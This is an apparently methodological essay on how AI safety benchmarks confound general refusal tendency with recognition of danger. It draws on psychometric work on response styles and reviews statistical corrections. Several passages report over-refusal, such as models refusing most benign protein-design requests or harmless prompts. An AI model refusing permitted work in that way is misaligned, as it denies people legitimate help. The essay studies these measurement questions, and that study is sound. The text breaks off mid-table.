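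Models can also earn identical scores on harmful requests without any special instruction. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on biological research requests, using a benchmark unrelated to the one about unanswerable questions but also called *RefusalBench*. Seven models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and xAI's Grok 4.20, refused all 15 clearly harmful requests in every trial. The main test had 141 protein-design requests in groups of three. Each group described the same kind of task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism.

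Kimi refused about 95% of the 141 requests. A third of the requests concerned ordinary human proteins, so it must have refused at least 84% of those. Grok ranked seventh for overall refusals, but its refusal rate was 79 percentage points higher for the riskiest proteins than for the ordinary ones. Refusing the riskiest requests was not always right, because they described legitimate research. The comparison still shows that two models with perfect scores on harmful requests can differ greatly in how well they separate risky work from routine work.

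### Counting harm instead of refusals

The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas seems to contradict the OR-Bench result. Across 21 models, they found a correlation of −0.03 between refusing benign prompts and producing unsafe content in response to toxic ones. They conclude that the two failures are effectively independent.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Cui and colleagues used refusals for both measures in their correlation. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a response to a toxic prompt as a failure only if its content was unsafe, so a model could pass without refusing, for example by correcting a bigoted premise. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models given further training complied with harmful prompts more often than they produced harmful content, so some of their answers were safe without being refusals.

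The near-zero correlation also depends on one outlier, Airavata, the small Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the published OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.4, so models that refused more benign prompts tended to produce less harm. With so few models this is only suggestive, but the figures hardly show that the two measures are independent.

Harm was also difficult to measure. Two AI judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (r = 0.99) but poorly about unsafe content (r = 0.36). Unreliable measurement weakens correlations. If we treat the agreement between the judges as the reliability of each measure, a perfect correlation between over-refusal and unsafe content would appear as only about 0.6, the square root of 0.99 × 0.36.

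The audit's individual comparisons are more convincing than its overall correlation. On OR-Bench, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, both with 7 billion parameters, each refused under 1% of benign prompts, but the DeepSeek model produced unsafe content for 29.7% of toxic prompts, compared with 0.2% for the Qwen model. A difference in willingness to refuse harmless prompts cannot explain this gap, so models differ in how well they handle dangerous requests.

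### Where the refusal factor stops

Refusals of different kinds of harmful requests tend to correlate. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed responses to MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, and found a single dominant factor across all topics. It concludes that models refuse different harms mainly through one shared mechanism. A test of only harmful prompts cannot show whether that mechanism is good recognition of danger or a low threshold for refusing.

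Stewart and colleagues compared a single HarmBench score for each of 81 models with separate scores for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The separate scores predicted unseen responses better. Scores for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while copyright scores correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics will pass without refusing. After they removed the copyright prompts, separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions, but by much less.

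The correlation between safety rankings and refusal can disappear when the rankings include other kinds of tests. Deniz and colleagues examined a leaderboard that averaged seven tests of refusing harmful prompts with two that scanned responses for harmful language. Rankings on the seven refusal tests agreed fairly well with rankings on new harmful prompts (a rank correlation of 0.67). Including the other two tests reduced the correlation to −0.02.

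Privacy is another exception. In *SSP-Bench*, GPT-120B had the best score on harmful prompts, handling 99% of them safely, but it protected private information in only 33% of privacy tests. GPT-4o handled 68% of the harmful prompts safely but protected private information in 47% of privacy tests. Many of the privacy requests looked like routine office work, so a model that refuses when a request sounds dangerous is unlikely to refuse them. For example, when asked to paraphrase a confidential patient record, models leaked the targeted details 94% of the time on average.

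### What could produce a shared factor?

Benchmarks of harmful requests largely measure willingness to refuse, but benchmarks of truthfulness and privacy measure other things. How much an overall safety score reflects refusal depends on which tests its designers chose.

These correlations don't explain why some models are more willing to refuse. One company might train its model to refuse whenever it sees words such as "poison", while another might train its model to hold back whenever it is unsure whether an action could cause serious harm. Both models would refuse more requests on HarmBench and OR-Bench and score high on refusal strictness, even though the first has a response style and only the second has a disposition that might prevent an accident.

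To tell whether a model is reacting to alarming words or to the risk itself, researchers would have to change one while keeping the other the same.

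## What did psychologists conclude about response styles in human tests?

Psychologists have argued since the 1930s about a similar problem in people. People who describe themselves favourably on one questionnaire tend to do so on the next. They might have a habit of giving answers that look good, or they might really be calmer, kinder and more reliable than others.

### Answers people give when they are unsure

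In 1946 the American psychologist Lee Cronbach called such habits response sets. Samuel Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* defines a response set as a habit or passing inclination that makes people answer differently when a question's form changes but its content does not.

Cronbach studied true-or-false exams, where some students tick "true" whenever they are unsure. Suppose two students do this, and one knows 80% of the answers while the other knows 60%. Both get full marks on the true statements. They score 80% and 60% on the false statements, so only those statements show which student knows more. A safety test containing only harmful requests has the same flaw as an exam in which every answer is "true".

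Caution was one of the response styles that psychologists studied. Students who leave a question blank when they are unsure tend to score lower than students who guess, because a guesser usually knows something about the answer. Penalties for wrong answers do not fully solve this, since bold students still guess more than cautious ones. Cronbach recommended telling everyone to answer every question, unless the examiner wanted to measure caution itself.

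Messick and a colleague, Douglas Jackson, did most to promote the idea of response styles. They gave the name "response style" to response sets that last over time and also appear outside tests. They thought some of these styles reflected personality and were worth measuring, so they did not regard them all as noise.

### Did style dominate personality tests?

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long true-or-false questionnaire for assessing mental illness. Its scales differ in the share of items that score a point for "true". Jackson and Messick (1960), in *Acquiescence and the Factorial Interpretation of the MMPI*, reviewed all the available factor analyses and compared this share with each scale's loading on the largest factor. The correlations were consistently high, with four above 0.85. Jackson and Messick concluded that acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with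 statements regardless of their content, was a major source of differences in MMPI scores.

Jackson and Messick then estimated how much response style mattered among 201 prisoners, 194 psychiatric patients and 334 students. In *Response Styles and the Assessment of Psychopathology* (1961), they attributed about three-quarters of the variance that the scales shared, and half of the total variance, to acquiescence and a preference for desirable answers. In *Response Styles on the MMPI* (1961), they noted that these styles helped to separate patients from healthy people but made it harder to tell one disorder from another.

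Dicken (1967), in *'Acquiescence' in the MMPI*, identified a weakness in the evidence for acquiescence by showing that an item's content was closely related to whether "true" or "false" earned the point. If most items about strange experiences score for "true", for example, a factor that seems to reflect a tendency to agree may really reflect strange experiences.

Jack Block, a psychologist at Berkeley, replied to the style argument in *The Challenge of Response Sets* (1965). He rebuilt the MMPI scales so that each had as many items scored for "true" as for "false", which cancels out a habit of agreeing. The two large factors remained, and they matched how observers described the same people. In Harrington's *SRCD Oral History Interview* (1994), Block called the style argument one of several movements in psychology that claimed "what you think is there, isn't really there; it's only an artifact".

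*Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, an article in *Psychological Bulletin*, concludes that acquiescence was a major factor in tests of authoritarian attitudes but not in the MMPI. The authoritarianism tests used ambiguous statements and scored every item in the same direction. Five of the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed also score every item in the same direction, with refusal in place of agreement.

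### Do corrected scores agree better with a spouse's ratings?

Factor analysis alone could not settle the dispute, because both sides could explain the same correlations. Psychologists needed evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as ratings by someone who knew the person well.

*Social desirability scales* (McCrae and Costa, 1983) compared the self-reports of 215 people aged 27 to 89 with ratings by their spouses. It measured the tendency to give socially desirable answers using the scale from *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology* (Crowne and Marlowe, 1960), which has 33 true-or-false statements about behaviour that is admirable but rare or bad but common. Someone who claims never to have disliked anybody would score higher, either because they are flattering themselves or because they are unusually good-natured.

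If the scale measures only flattery, subtracting its effect from people's self-reports should bring them closer to their spouses' ratings. In *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings* (Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues, 2019), the correction moved them further apart. For neuroticism, a tendency to feel distress, the correlation between self-reports and spouse ratings fell from 0.58 to 0.49.

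The drop from 0.58 to 0.49 is larger than it looks. Neuroticism scores correlated −0.49 with the desirability scale, so the two shared about 24% of their variance. If all of that had been noise, removing it would have raised agreement to 0.58 / √0.76, or about 0.67. Because agreement fell instead, desirability scores must also have correlated with spouses' ratings of neuroticism, at about −0.31. McCrae and Costa concluded that the scale measured more substance than style. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) report that later studies also failed to show that such corrections improve agreement with other people's ratings.

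Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues object that spouses may give flattering answers too. If both partners do, some of their agreement comes from this shared flattery, and a correction would reduce that agreement even if the desirability scale measured only style. They tested this with 70 Icelandic couples. One partner described their own personality, the other rated that person, and both completed the desirability scale about themselves.

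| Trait | Correlation between self-rating and own desirability score | Correlation between spouse's rating and spouse's desirability score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.38 | −0.27 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Openness | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Agreeableness | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The figures in the right-hand column are hard to explain by the partner's actual personality, because a spouse's desirability score does not describe it. Spouse ratings are therefore not the unbiased standard McCrae and Costa took them to be.

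Still, shared flattery probably does not explain the whole drop. If it did, a person's desirability score would be related to the spouse's rating only because the spouse has a similar tendency to flatter. Even if partners' scores matched perfectly, the correlation with neuroticism ratings would be −0.27, weaker than the −0.31 needed to explain the drop. But the sample is small and the scale measures flattery imperfectly, so the real effect could be larger.

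McCrae and Costa's volunteers were also anonymous and, unlike job applicants, had no reason to lie. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people to make a good impression made their self-reports agree less with other people's ratings of them.

Some differences between people last even when the situation encourages everyone to look good. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* describes two groups of 57 and 62 army officer trainees who took social desirability scales as applicants and again three years later. They generally scored higher as applicants, but their rank order was fairly stable. Gupta and Tanwisuth found something similar in AI models, whose refusal thresholds changed with the system prompt but differed much more between models.

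### Does correction help employers?

In a meta-analysis, *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996) found that social desirability scores did not predict job performance, school success or counterproductive behaviour at work, although they were related to real differences in emotional stability and conscientiousness. Removing the effect of desirability from personality scores did not reduce how well they predicted job performance.

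So the correction neither helped nor hurt employers. A tendency can be related to real traits and still not improve predictions of a particular outcome.

This result describes applicants as a whole, but an employer hires from the top of the ranking. If a few applicants exaggerate wildly, they could take most of the jobs while barely changing the overall correlation. A company that picks the highest-scoring model on a safety leaderboard runs a similar risk.

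### Is there a general factor of personality?

Scores on the traits in the table, known as the Big Five, tend to correlate. People who describe themselves as calm are more likely to describe themselves as agreeable and conscientious. Using factor analysis, psychologists can extract a single factor from these correlations, called the general factor of personality. Some think it reflects a real ability to cope with life and get on with other people. Others think it mostly reflects how favourably people describe themselves or anyone else they rate.

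The Icelandic couples show how the second explanation could work. Spouses with high desirability scores tended to rate their partners as calmer, more agreeable and more conscientious, which would make those traits correlate even if they were unrelated. But the effect seems small. A bias that correlates at −0.27 with neuroticism and 0.33 with conscientiousness would create a correlation of only about −0.09 between them.

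Rewording questionnaire items in neutral language shrinks the general factor, which supports the bias explanation. But neutral wording may also remove some of the trait, because it is hard to ask about cruelty or reliability without implying a judgement.

Messick doubted that desirable answers could be explained simply as lies or as accurate self-descriptions. He thought people were unlikely to lie so often, especially when they were only taking part in research, and that accurate answers were unlikely to produce one dominant factor so closely tied to desirability. He suggested that many people sincerely see themselves too favourably. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the general factor is real.

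### Correcting for a habit of agreeing

Acquiescence is easier to separate from a trait than desirability is, because a questionnaire can include statements with opposite meanings. Suppose Ana and Ben rate their agreement from 1 to 5. Ana gives "I enjoy parties" a 5 and "I prefer a quiet night at home" a 3, while Ben gives them a 4 and a 2. Both rate parties two points higher than staying in, so they are equally sociable. Ana would look more sociable on the first statement alone because she agrees more with both statements.

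When a test measures sociability with two oppositely worded items, the difference between the two answers measures sociability, and their average measures acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content. In signal detection theory, the formulas for d' and c similarly separate a person's ability to recognize an item from their threshold for saying they recognize it.

Researchers cannot make this correction if every item scores in the same direction. *Acquiescence Bias*, a chapter of an online psychometrics textbook, warns that such a questionnaire may produce factors that look cleaner only because the bias is harder to see. Including items with opposite meanings can also cause problems, because negative wording confuses some people and the positive and negative items may form separate factors that have nothing to do with personality. The chapter concludes that there is no universal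 answer to whether a questionnaire should include both kinds.

These arguments concern the structure of questionnaires. A correction can make the factors easier to interpret without making the scores better at predicting behaviour.

### When is a shared component noise?

The human research supports treating a component that many test scores share as noise only if removing it improves the prediction of an independent criterion, an outside measure of what the tests are supposed to predict. If removing the component makes prediction worse, it contained something real, and if prediction stays the same, removing it isn't worthwhile for that purpose. Finding a large shared factor, as Jackson and Messick did, isn't enough to show that the factor is noise.

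The criterion must not share the suspected bias, and spouse ratings may have shared it. A second refusal benchmark scored by the same judge would be a poor criterion for AI models, because it would reward the same tendency to refuse.

Whether a response style counts as noise also depends on the purpose of the test. Jackson and Messick's response styles helped to identify patients but made a specific diagnosis harder. General caution could similarly help predict whether an agent deletes the wrong files but not whether it recognises a dangerous chemical.

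A correction can remove both noise and useful information. McCrae and Costa's result shows that this correction removed more useful information than noise, though some people may still have described themselves too favorably.

### How AI models differ from human test-takers

Researchers have far fewer AI models to test than human participants. With McCrae and Costa's 215 participants, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.66. With 20 models, the same correlation would have an interval from about 0.19 to 0.81, which is too wide to show whether a modest correction had helped.

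Developers often build several models from the same base model or train one on another's answers, so ten models that refuse the same request may all have picked up the tendency from one earlier model. Counting them as ten independent cases would make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

Another difference is that developers train models on the subject matter of the tests. A company that wants its model to refuse requests for weapons will train it on such requests, which are also common in safety benchmarks. The closest human equivalent is a job applicant who has practised for a personality test. In both cases, the preparation may improve the score more than it improves behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

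But researchers can run experiments on models that psychologists cannot run on people. Psychologists can ask volunteers to exaggerate their virtues, but they cannot copy a person and remove the copy's tendency to exaggerate. A developer can copy a model, train the copy to be less cautious and give both versions the same tasks. If the less cautious copy causes more damage, that is more direct evidence that caution prevents damage than a correlation across unrelated models would be. The developer would still have to check that the training had not also made the copy worse at recognising danger.

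## Can statistics separate general caution from specific safety traits?

Few researchers can retrain a frontier model to be less cautious and see what goes wrong. Most have only a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. From this they have to work out how much of a safety score comes from general caution and how much from something narrower, such as recognising fraud or protecting private data. Researchers can use several methods to do this, but most depend on an assumption about caution that they cannot confirm from the scores.

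### Partialling out refusals of harmless requests

The simplest method uses control items, harmless requests that a model has no good reason to refuse. The share that a model refuses serves as its caution score. The analyst then estimates how strongly two safety scores would correlate among models that were equally cautious. This is the partial correlation:

r₁₂.c = (r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) / √[(1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²)]

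Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two safety scores, and r₁c and r₂c are their correlations with the caution score. Suppose the safety scores correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.75 with caution. The partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.5625) / (1 − 0.5625), or about 0.54. Caution seems to explain some, but not all, of the agreement between the safety scores.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found correlations of 0.89, −0.77 and −0.67 among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench's hard subset. From these, we can calculate that the partial correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is about 0.79, so most of their agreement remains after controlling for over-refusal.

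Partialling can also turn a measure of willingness to refuse into a measure of recognising danger. Suppose refusals of harmful and harmless requests correlate at 0.7. On the rough assumptions used earlier, the threshold then accounts for 85% of the variance in harmful-request refusals and recognition for 15%. Regressing those refusals on the harmless ones leaves (1 + 0.7) × d'/2 − (1 − 0.7) × c. Recognition accounts for 85% of the variance in this remainder, and the threshold for 15%.

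### Noisy controls and over-correction

The formula assumes that the control measures caution without error. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and over 120 days they correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to about zero. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, because the ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 60% of their variance was random error.

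The partial correlation of 0.54 could be an illusion of the same kind. If the caution score has a reliability of 0.80, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, correcting for its measurement error lowers the partial correlation to 0.33. If the reliability is 0.70, the partial correlation falls to about zero, and caution could explain all the agreement between the two safety tests.

Testing more models doesn't help, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect whatever the control failed to remove. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often an analyst would wrongly conclude that a link remained after controlling for its true cause, an error a proper test would make 5% of the time. With a reliability of 0.40, the error rate was 19% in one scenario with 300 cases and 48% in another with 3,000, although the underlying correlations were weaker in the second.

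Westfall and Yarkoni also found that a moderately reliable control could do worse than a very unreliable one. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) traced this to an assumption that the control and the predictor are equally unreliable. When only the control has error, making it more reliable always reduces the false association, so a better measure of caution is worth having.

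A long test can have little random error and still fail to measure much of what "general caution" means. OR-Bench's hard subset has over 1,300 prompts, but they all sound alarming. Deniz and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.16) between scores on XSTest and on their own over-refusal test. Al Hasan and Biswas found that several models refused far more harmless prompts on XSTest than on OR-Bench. Controlling for only one of these scores may therefore fail to remove most of a model's general caution.

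Controlling for a caution score can also remove the safety trait being studied. Suppose the score comes from tasks in which an agent should check before overwriting a file, and two safety tests cover other kinds of data loss. If the safety tests correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.90 with the caution score, their partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about −0.05. The analyst might conclude that the safety tests correlate only because of a nuisance factor, when the caution score was a third test of the same trait.

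### Two explanations for the same correlations

A perfect control would not settle whether caution is noise. Take the same correlations, 0.80 between the safety scores and 0.75 between each score and caution, and suppose that all three measures are accurate. Each safety score is then part caution and part something else:

safety score = 0.75 × caution + 0.66 × remainder

The remainders for the two tests correlate at 0.54. This equation fits two very different situations.

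In the first case, caution is a style that leads models to turn down requests in tests but has no effect on how safely they behave in real use. Safe behaviour depends only on the rest of the test score. In the second case, caution causes safe behaviour because the same reluctance that earns a model points in tests also stops it from deleting the wrong files. Safe behaviour then depends on the whole score. Suppose that in each case the part of the score that matters correlates at 0.60 with safe behaviour.

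| | Caution is a style | Caution is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two safety scores | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of each with caution | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of the raw score with safe conduct | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of the adjusted score with safe conduct | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Partialling out caution makes the safety score a better guide to conduct if caution is a style, but removes real signal if caution is a cause of that conduct. The first two rows of the table are identical across columns, so an analyst can't determine from the benchmark scores alone which column applies.

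Statisticians call this an identification problem. Zoh and colleagues describe it in nutrition research, where a scientist might study energy intake and blood pressure while controlling for salt. Salt could be a common cause of both, a step by which one affects the other, or merely correlated with energy intake. All three possibilities produce the same correlations and call for the same statistical test. As with the personality questionnaires, only evidence from outside the tests can show which explanation is right.

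### Bifactor models

Partialling needs a separate measure of caution. A bifactor model instead infers a general factor from the safety scores themselves. It treats each response as the sum of a general factor that affects every test, a specific factor that affects only one group of tests, and error:

response = λ_g × general factor + λ_s × specific factor + error

The λs are loadings. In a safety suite, the general factor might be caution and the specific factors might be privacy and truthfulness. The standard version assumes that the factors are uncorrelated. If careful models also tend to protect privacy, the general factor includes this overlap, and the privacy factor covers only the privacy behaviour that caution does not predict.

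In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted models of this kind to over 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard of language models. The six benchmarks measured capabilities such as mathematics and following instructions, so the results concern the method more than caution. The bifactor model predicted held-out answers well, with an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. A more flexible version, which let the specific factors correlate, matched the correlations slightly better, but its AUC on held-out answers was only 0.77 because it had fitted quirks of the data.

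The flexible models could also fit well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a specific factor measures the trait it is named after.

The general factor also needs interpreting. It rose strongly with model size in Hardy and colleagues' data, and in a safety suite it could reflect caution, a shared scoring method or overall quality. Tests that score refusal in opposite directions help narrow this down. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single factor to individual prompts, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had loadings of 0.92 and 0.90, while OR-Bench-Hard had a loading of −0.64. The opposite signs suggest that the factor reflects willingness to refuse rather than overall safety.

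Specific factors may measure little once the general factor is removed. *Seeking certainty about Intolerance of Uncertainty* reports an example from a questionnaire on how badly people cope with uncertainty. Its general factor correlated with related questionnaires about as strongly as the total score did. The two specific factors, one about wanting to know the future and one about freezing when unsure, did not correlate with outside measures in this way. In a safety suite, separate scores for fraud, malware and privacy could likewise add nothing reliable to the general score.

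### Crossing traits with methods

Two tests can agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design, which measures several traits by several methods and compares all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait should agree even when their methods differ, and they should agree more than measures of different traits that share a method.

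Desai and colleagues adapted the idea to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and labeled each benchmark by what its designers said it measured, such as "refusal" or "bias". After dropping eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, they compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Capability benchmarks with the same label generally produced similar rankings, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. Some pairs of refusal benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

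They also tested whether one trait or two better predicted a model's responses to a pair of benchmarks. Using two traits raised the AUC by 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks, by 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks, and by 0.062 for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark. The last increase was the largest for any pair of concepts, but it doesn't by itself show that refusal and over-refusal are different traits. The one-trait model can't represent scores that move in opposite directions, so a single trait of caution would also produce a large increase unless the analyst reversed one of the scores first.

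The scoring format of a benchmark mattered more than the concept it was meant to measure. In a regression by Desai and colleagues that predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlated, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared scoring format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers.

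Existing benchmarks don't combine every concept with every format, so these effects are hard to separate completely. But *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separated the prompts from the scorers in five benchmarks of harmful requests, then scored the responses to every set of prompts with every scorer. A scorer here includes the judge model, its instructions and the cut-off for calling a response unsafe. Each of 13 open models answered each prompt once, and all five scorers assessed the same answer.

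Changing the scorer tended to move a model's estimated rate of unsafe responses more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. The pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. In one case, a scorer rated 97% of the responses to its own benchmark's prompts unsafe, while the other four rated between about 12% and 45% of the same responses unsafe.

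The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under every combination, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. An analyst who controls for caution could therefore get a different result by changing only the judge.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then treated types of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. For fraud, rankings from different benchmarks correlated at 0.84, barely more than the 0.81 correlation between fraud and other harms within one benchmark. For privacy, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.69, so the choice of benchmark affected the ranking more than the type of harm did. Only four of the ten harms passed Campbell and Fiske's test, all by 0.03 or less.

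The high correlations between scores on different harms would fit a general willingness to refuse. But three of the 13 models had been altered to stop them refusing. Such models tend to score badly on every harm, which raises all the correlations, so the general factor may be weaker among ordinary models. The study also included no harmless prompts, so it couldn't separate how readily a model refuses from how well it recognizes harm.

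### Forced choices and reversed questions

Another approach is to design questions on which general caution doesn't raise a model's score. Questionnaires use reversed wording to detect a habit of agreeing, and the same method can detect a habit of saying no. A model has that habit if it answers "no" to both "Is it safe to delete this folder?" and "Is it risky to delete this folder?"

A forced-choice question offers several actions and no option to refuse, so a model can't earn points by refusing everything. For example, an agent might have to choose between sharing a customer's address with a courier and delaying a delivery.

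The format assumes that the options differ only in the trait of interest. It also creates a problem for research on caution, because declining to choose may be the behaviour the tester wants to study. If every question offers a choice between two safety traits, a model that scores higher on one must score lower on the other. Such a test can show which trait is stronger in a model but not whether the model is cautious overall.

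### Counting too little and too much as failure

All the methods so far treat a higher score as more of something good or more of something to remove. The "ideal band" of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues is an exception. Each question has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and a model with propensity θ succeeds with probability

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band. Suppose a question requires risk aversion between −1 and 2. With their standard settings, a model at 0.5 always succeeds, a model at either limit succeeds about 55% of the time, and models at −2 and 3 succeed about 14% of the time. The last two would get the same score on this question, one because it has too little risk aversion and the other because it has too much, but questions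 with other bands would distinguish them.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. A language model estimated the band for each question from a written rubric. The researchers then used system prompts to push 12 models to seven levels of each propensity. The measured level usually followed the prompt, with correlations above 0.9 for most models and propensities. Without such a prompt, GPT-4o scored as risk-seeking, at −1.34 on a scale where 0 is neutral.

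They also tested whether propensities helped predict which questions a model would get right on six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams. Adding each question's propensity ratings to its capability ratings raised the AUC by 0.019 on a benchmark left out of the training data, but made no clear difference on the benchmarks used in training. The gain is small, although risk aversion is unlikely to matter much in exams.

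The method avoids declaring caution good or bad in general, but someone still has to decide how much each task requires, which is hard to do consistently. Romero and colleagues had one language model write 8,376 questions with intended bands and another estimate the bands without seeing them. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%. Each question detects either too much or too little of a propensity, but not both, so a tester needs a mixture of the two kinds to find a model's level.

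### Changing only the danger

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by editing the requests. The following set changes the danger and the wording separately:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | "Nuke the cache folder" | "Nuke the only backup" |
| Plain words | "Clear the cache folder" | "Clear the only backup" |

A model will balk at the top row if it reacts to wording and at the right-hand column if it reacts to risk. Over many such sets, the average across all four cells measures general caution, the difference between the columns measures recognition of danger, and the difference between the rows measures sensitivity to wording. A researcher can calculate all three for a single model, whereas factor analysis needs a large group of models.

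Subtracting raw percentages would give a score that again depends on a model's general caution. Models A and B from the earlier example have almost the same d', but the gap between their two refusal rates is 80 points for A and 68 for B. The researcher should therefore convert the rates with the z function before subtracting.

Comparing matched requests is valid only if the edit changes nothing except what the researcher intended. Replacing "cache folder" with "only backup" also makes the request less common, and a model might hesitate because similar requests were rare in its training data.

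*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals (2026)* examined the internals of open models to compare refusals of dangerous requests with refusals made because the model doesn't know the answer. It used matched sets of four prompts and controlled training to separate refusal from the content of the prompts. Both kinds of refusal shared a common component, and each also had components of its own. This is better evidence of a general tendency than a correlation between benchmarks, because it comes from the models' internal workings. But the study covers only single messages, and a shared mechanism could underlie either a useful disposition or just a style.

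### How many independent models are there?

Related models are common in these samples, a problem that Hardy and colleagues call "pseudo-replication". Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected 192 models, of which 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen series and 88 come from just four developers.

A rule from survey sampling gives a rough idea of how much this weakens the evidence. If families have m members on average and members resemble each other with a correlation of ρ, then n models are equivalent to about n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. For example, if 134 models came from 30 families and ρ were 0.8, they would be equivalent to about 35 independent models. The 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.54 would then widen from 0.41–0.65 to about 0.25–0.74. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated the uncertainty of their correlations.

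Pooling models from different developers can also hide a trade-off within one developer's models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control (2026)* gave 72 models harmful instructions for a care robot and a matching set of harmless ones. Across all the models, it found no significant correlation between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones, and concluded that the safer models were not just refusing everything. But among the seven Claude models and the seven Gemini models, those that carried out fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations of −0.89 and −0.82 respectively. These figures need replication because each family had only seven models and the researchers separated the families only after noticing a pattern.

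Errors can also be correlated across tests. If a judge counts any answer with a warning as a refusal, models that add warnings will score higher on every test it marks, which looks like a general trait. If the same judge marks the control items, partialling out caution also removes this error. If a different judge marks them, the error stays in the safety scores and can look like a specific trait that the tests share.

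### What should researchers report?

A researcher who adjusts safety scores for caution should publish the raw scores beside the adjusted ones and report refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately. Readers can then calculate d' and c or try another correction. The researcher should also describe the control items, estimate their reliability, and show how the result changes if the reliability is lower than estimated or if a different over-refusal test is used as the control.

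Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the full scoring procedure, including the judge's version, instructions and cut-off, and checking whether a claim still holds with a different reasonable scorer. Studies should report the number of model families as well as the number of models, and their margins of error should account for similarities within families. Reporting any uncertainty would be an improvement, since a review cited in *EvalSafetyGap* found that only 16% of 445 articles about benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

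The researcher should also say whether they are treating caution as a style or as a cause of safe behaviour, and name an outcome that could prove that assumption wrong. For an agent that manages files, this might be how often it destroys data in tasks not used in the adjustment.

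## Is caution one stable disposition or several separate habits?

A person who is careful with money may still drive recklessly. Similarly, an AI model could refuse alarming requests but guess at facts it doesn't know, or ask plenty of questions but use tools carelessly. If caution is a single disposition, a model that refuses more than others should also abstain more often, ask more questions and use tools more reluctantly.

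Thresholds from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, so Dong and colleagues built FlipAct, a test released in October 2026 that puts every model and every question on the same scale.

### A computed scale of evidence

FlipAct describes a physical situation, names a tool and asks whether using it would be a wise choice. The situation has a value v, where 0 is normal and the words "slightly", "very" and "dangerously" stand for distances of 1, 2 and 3 from normal. Each tool has a direction δ, which is +1 or −1, and a strength μ from 1 to 3. Using the tool moves the situation to v + δμ. The evidence for acting is how much closer to normal this brings it:

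ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The correct answer is Yes whenever ΔU is above 0. Language models judged what each tool does, but a fixed rule computed all the answers. Here are five questions about a person's temperature:

| Situation | Tool | Situation afterwards | ΔU | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
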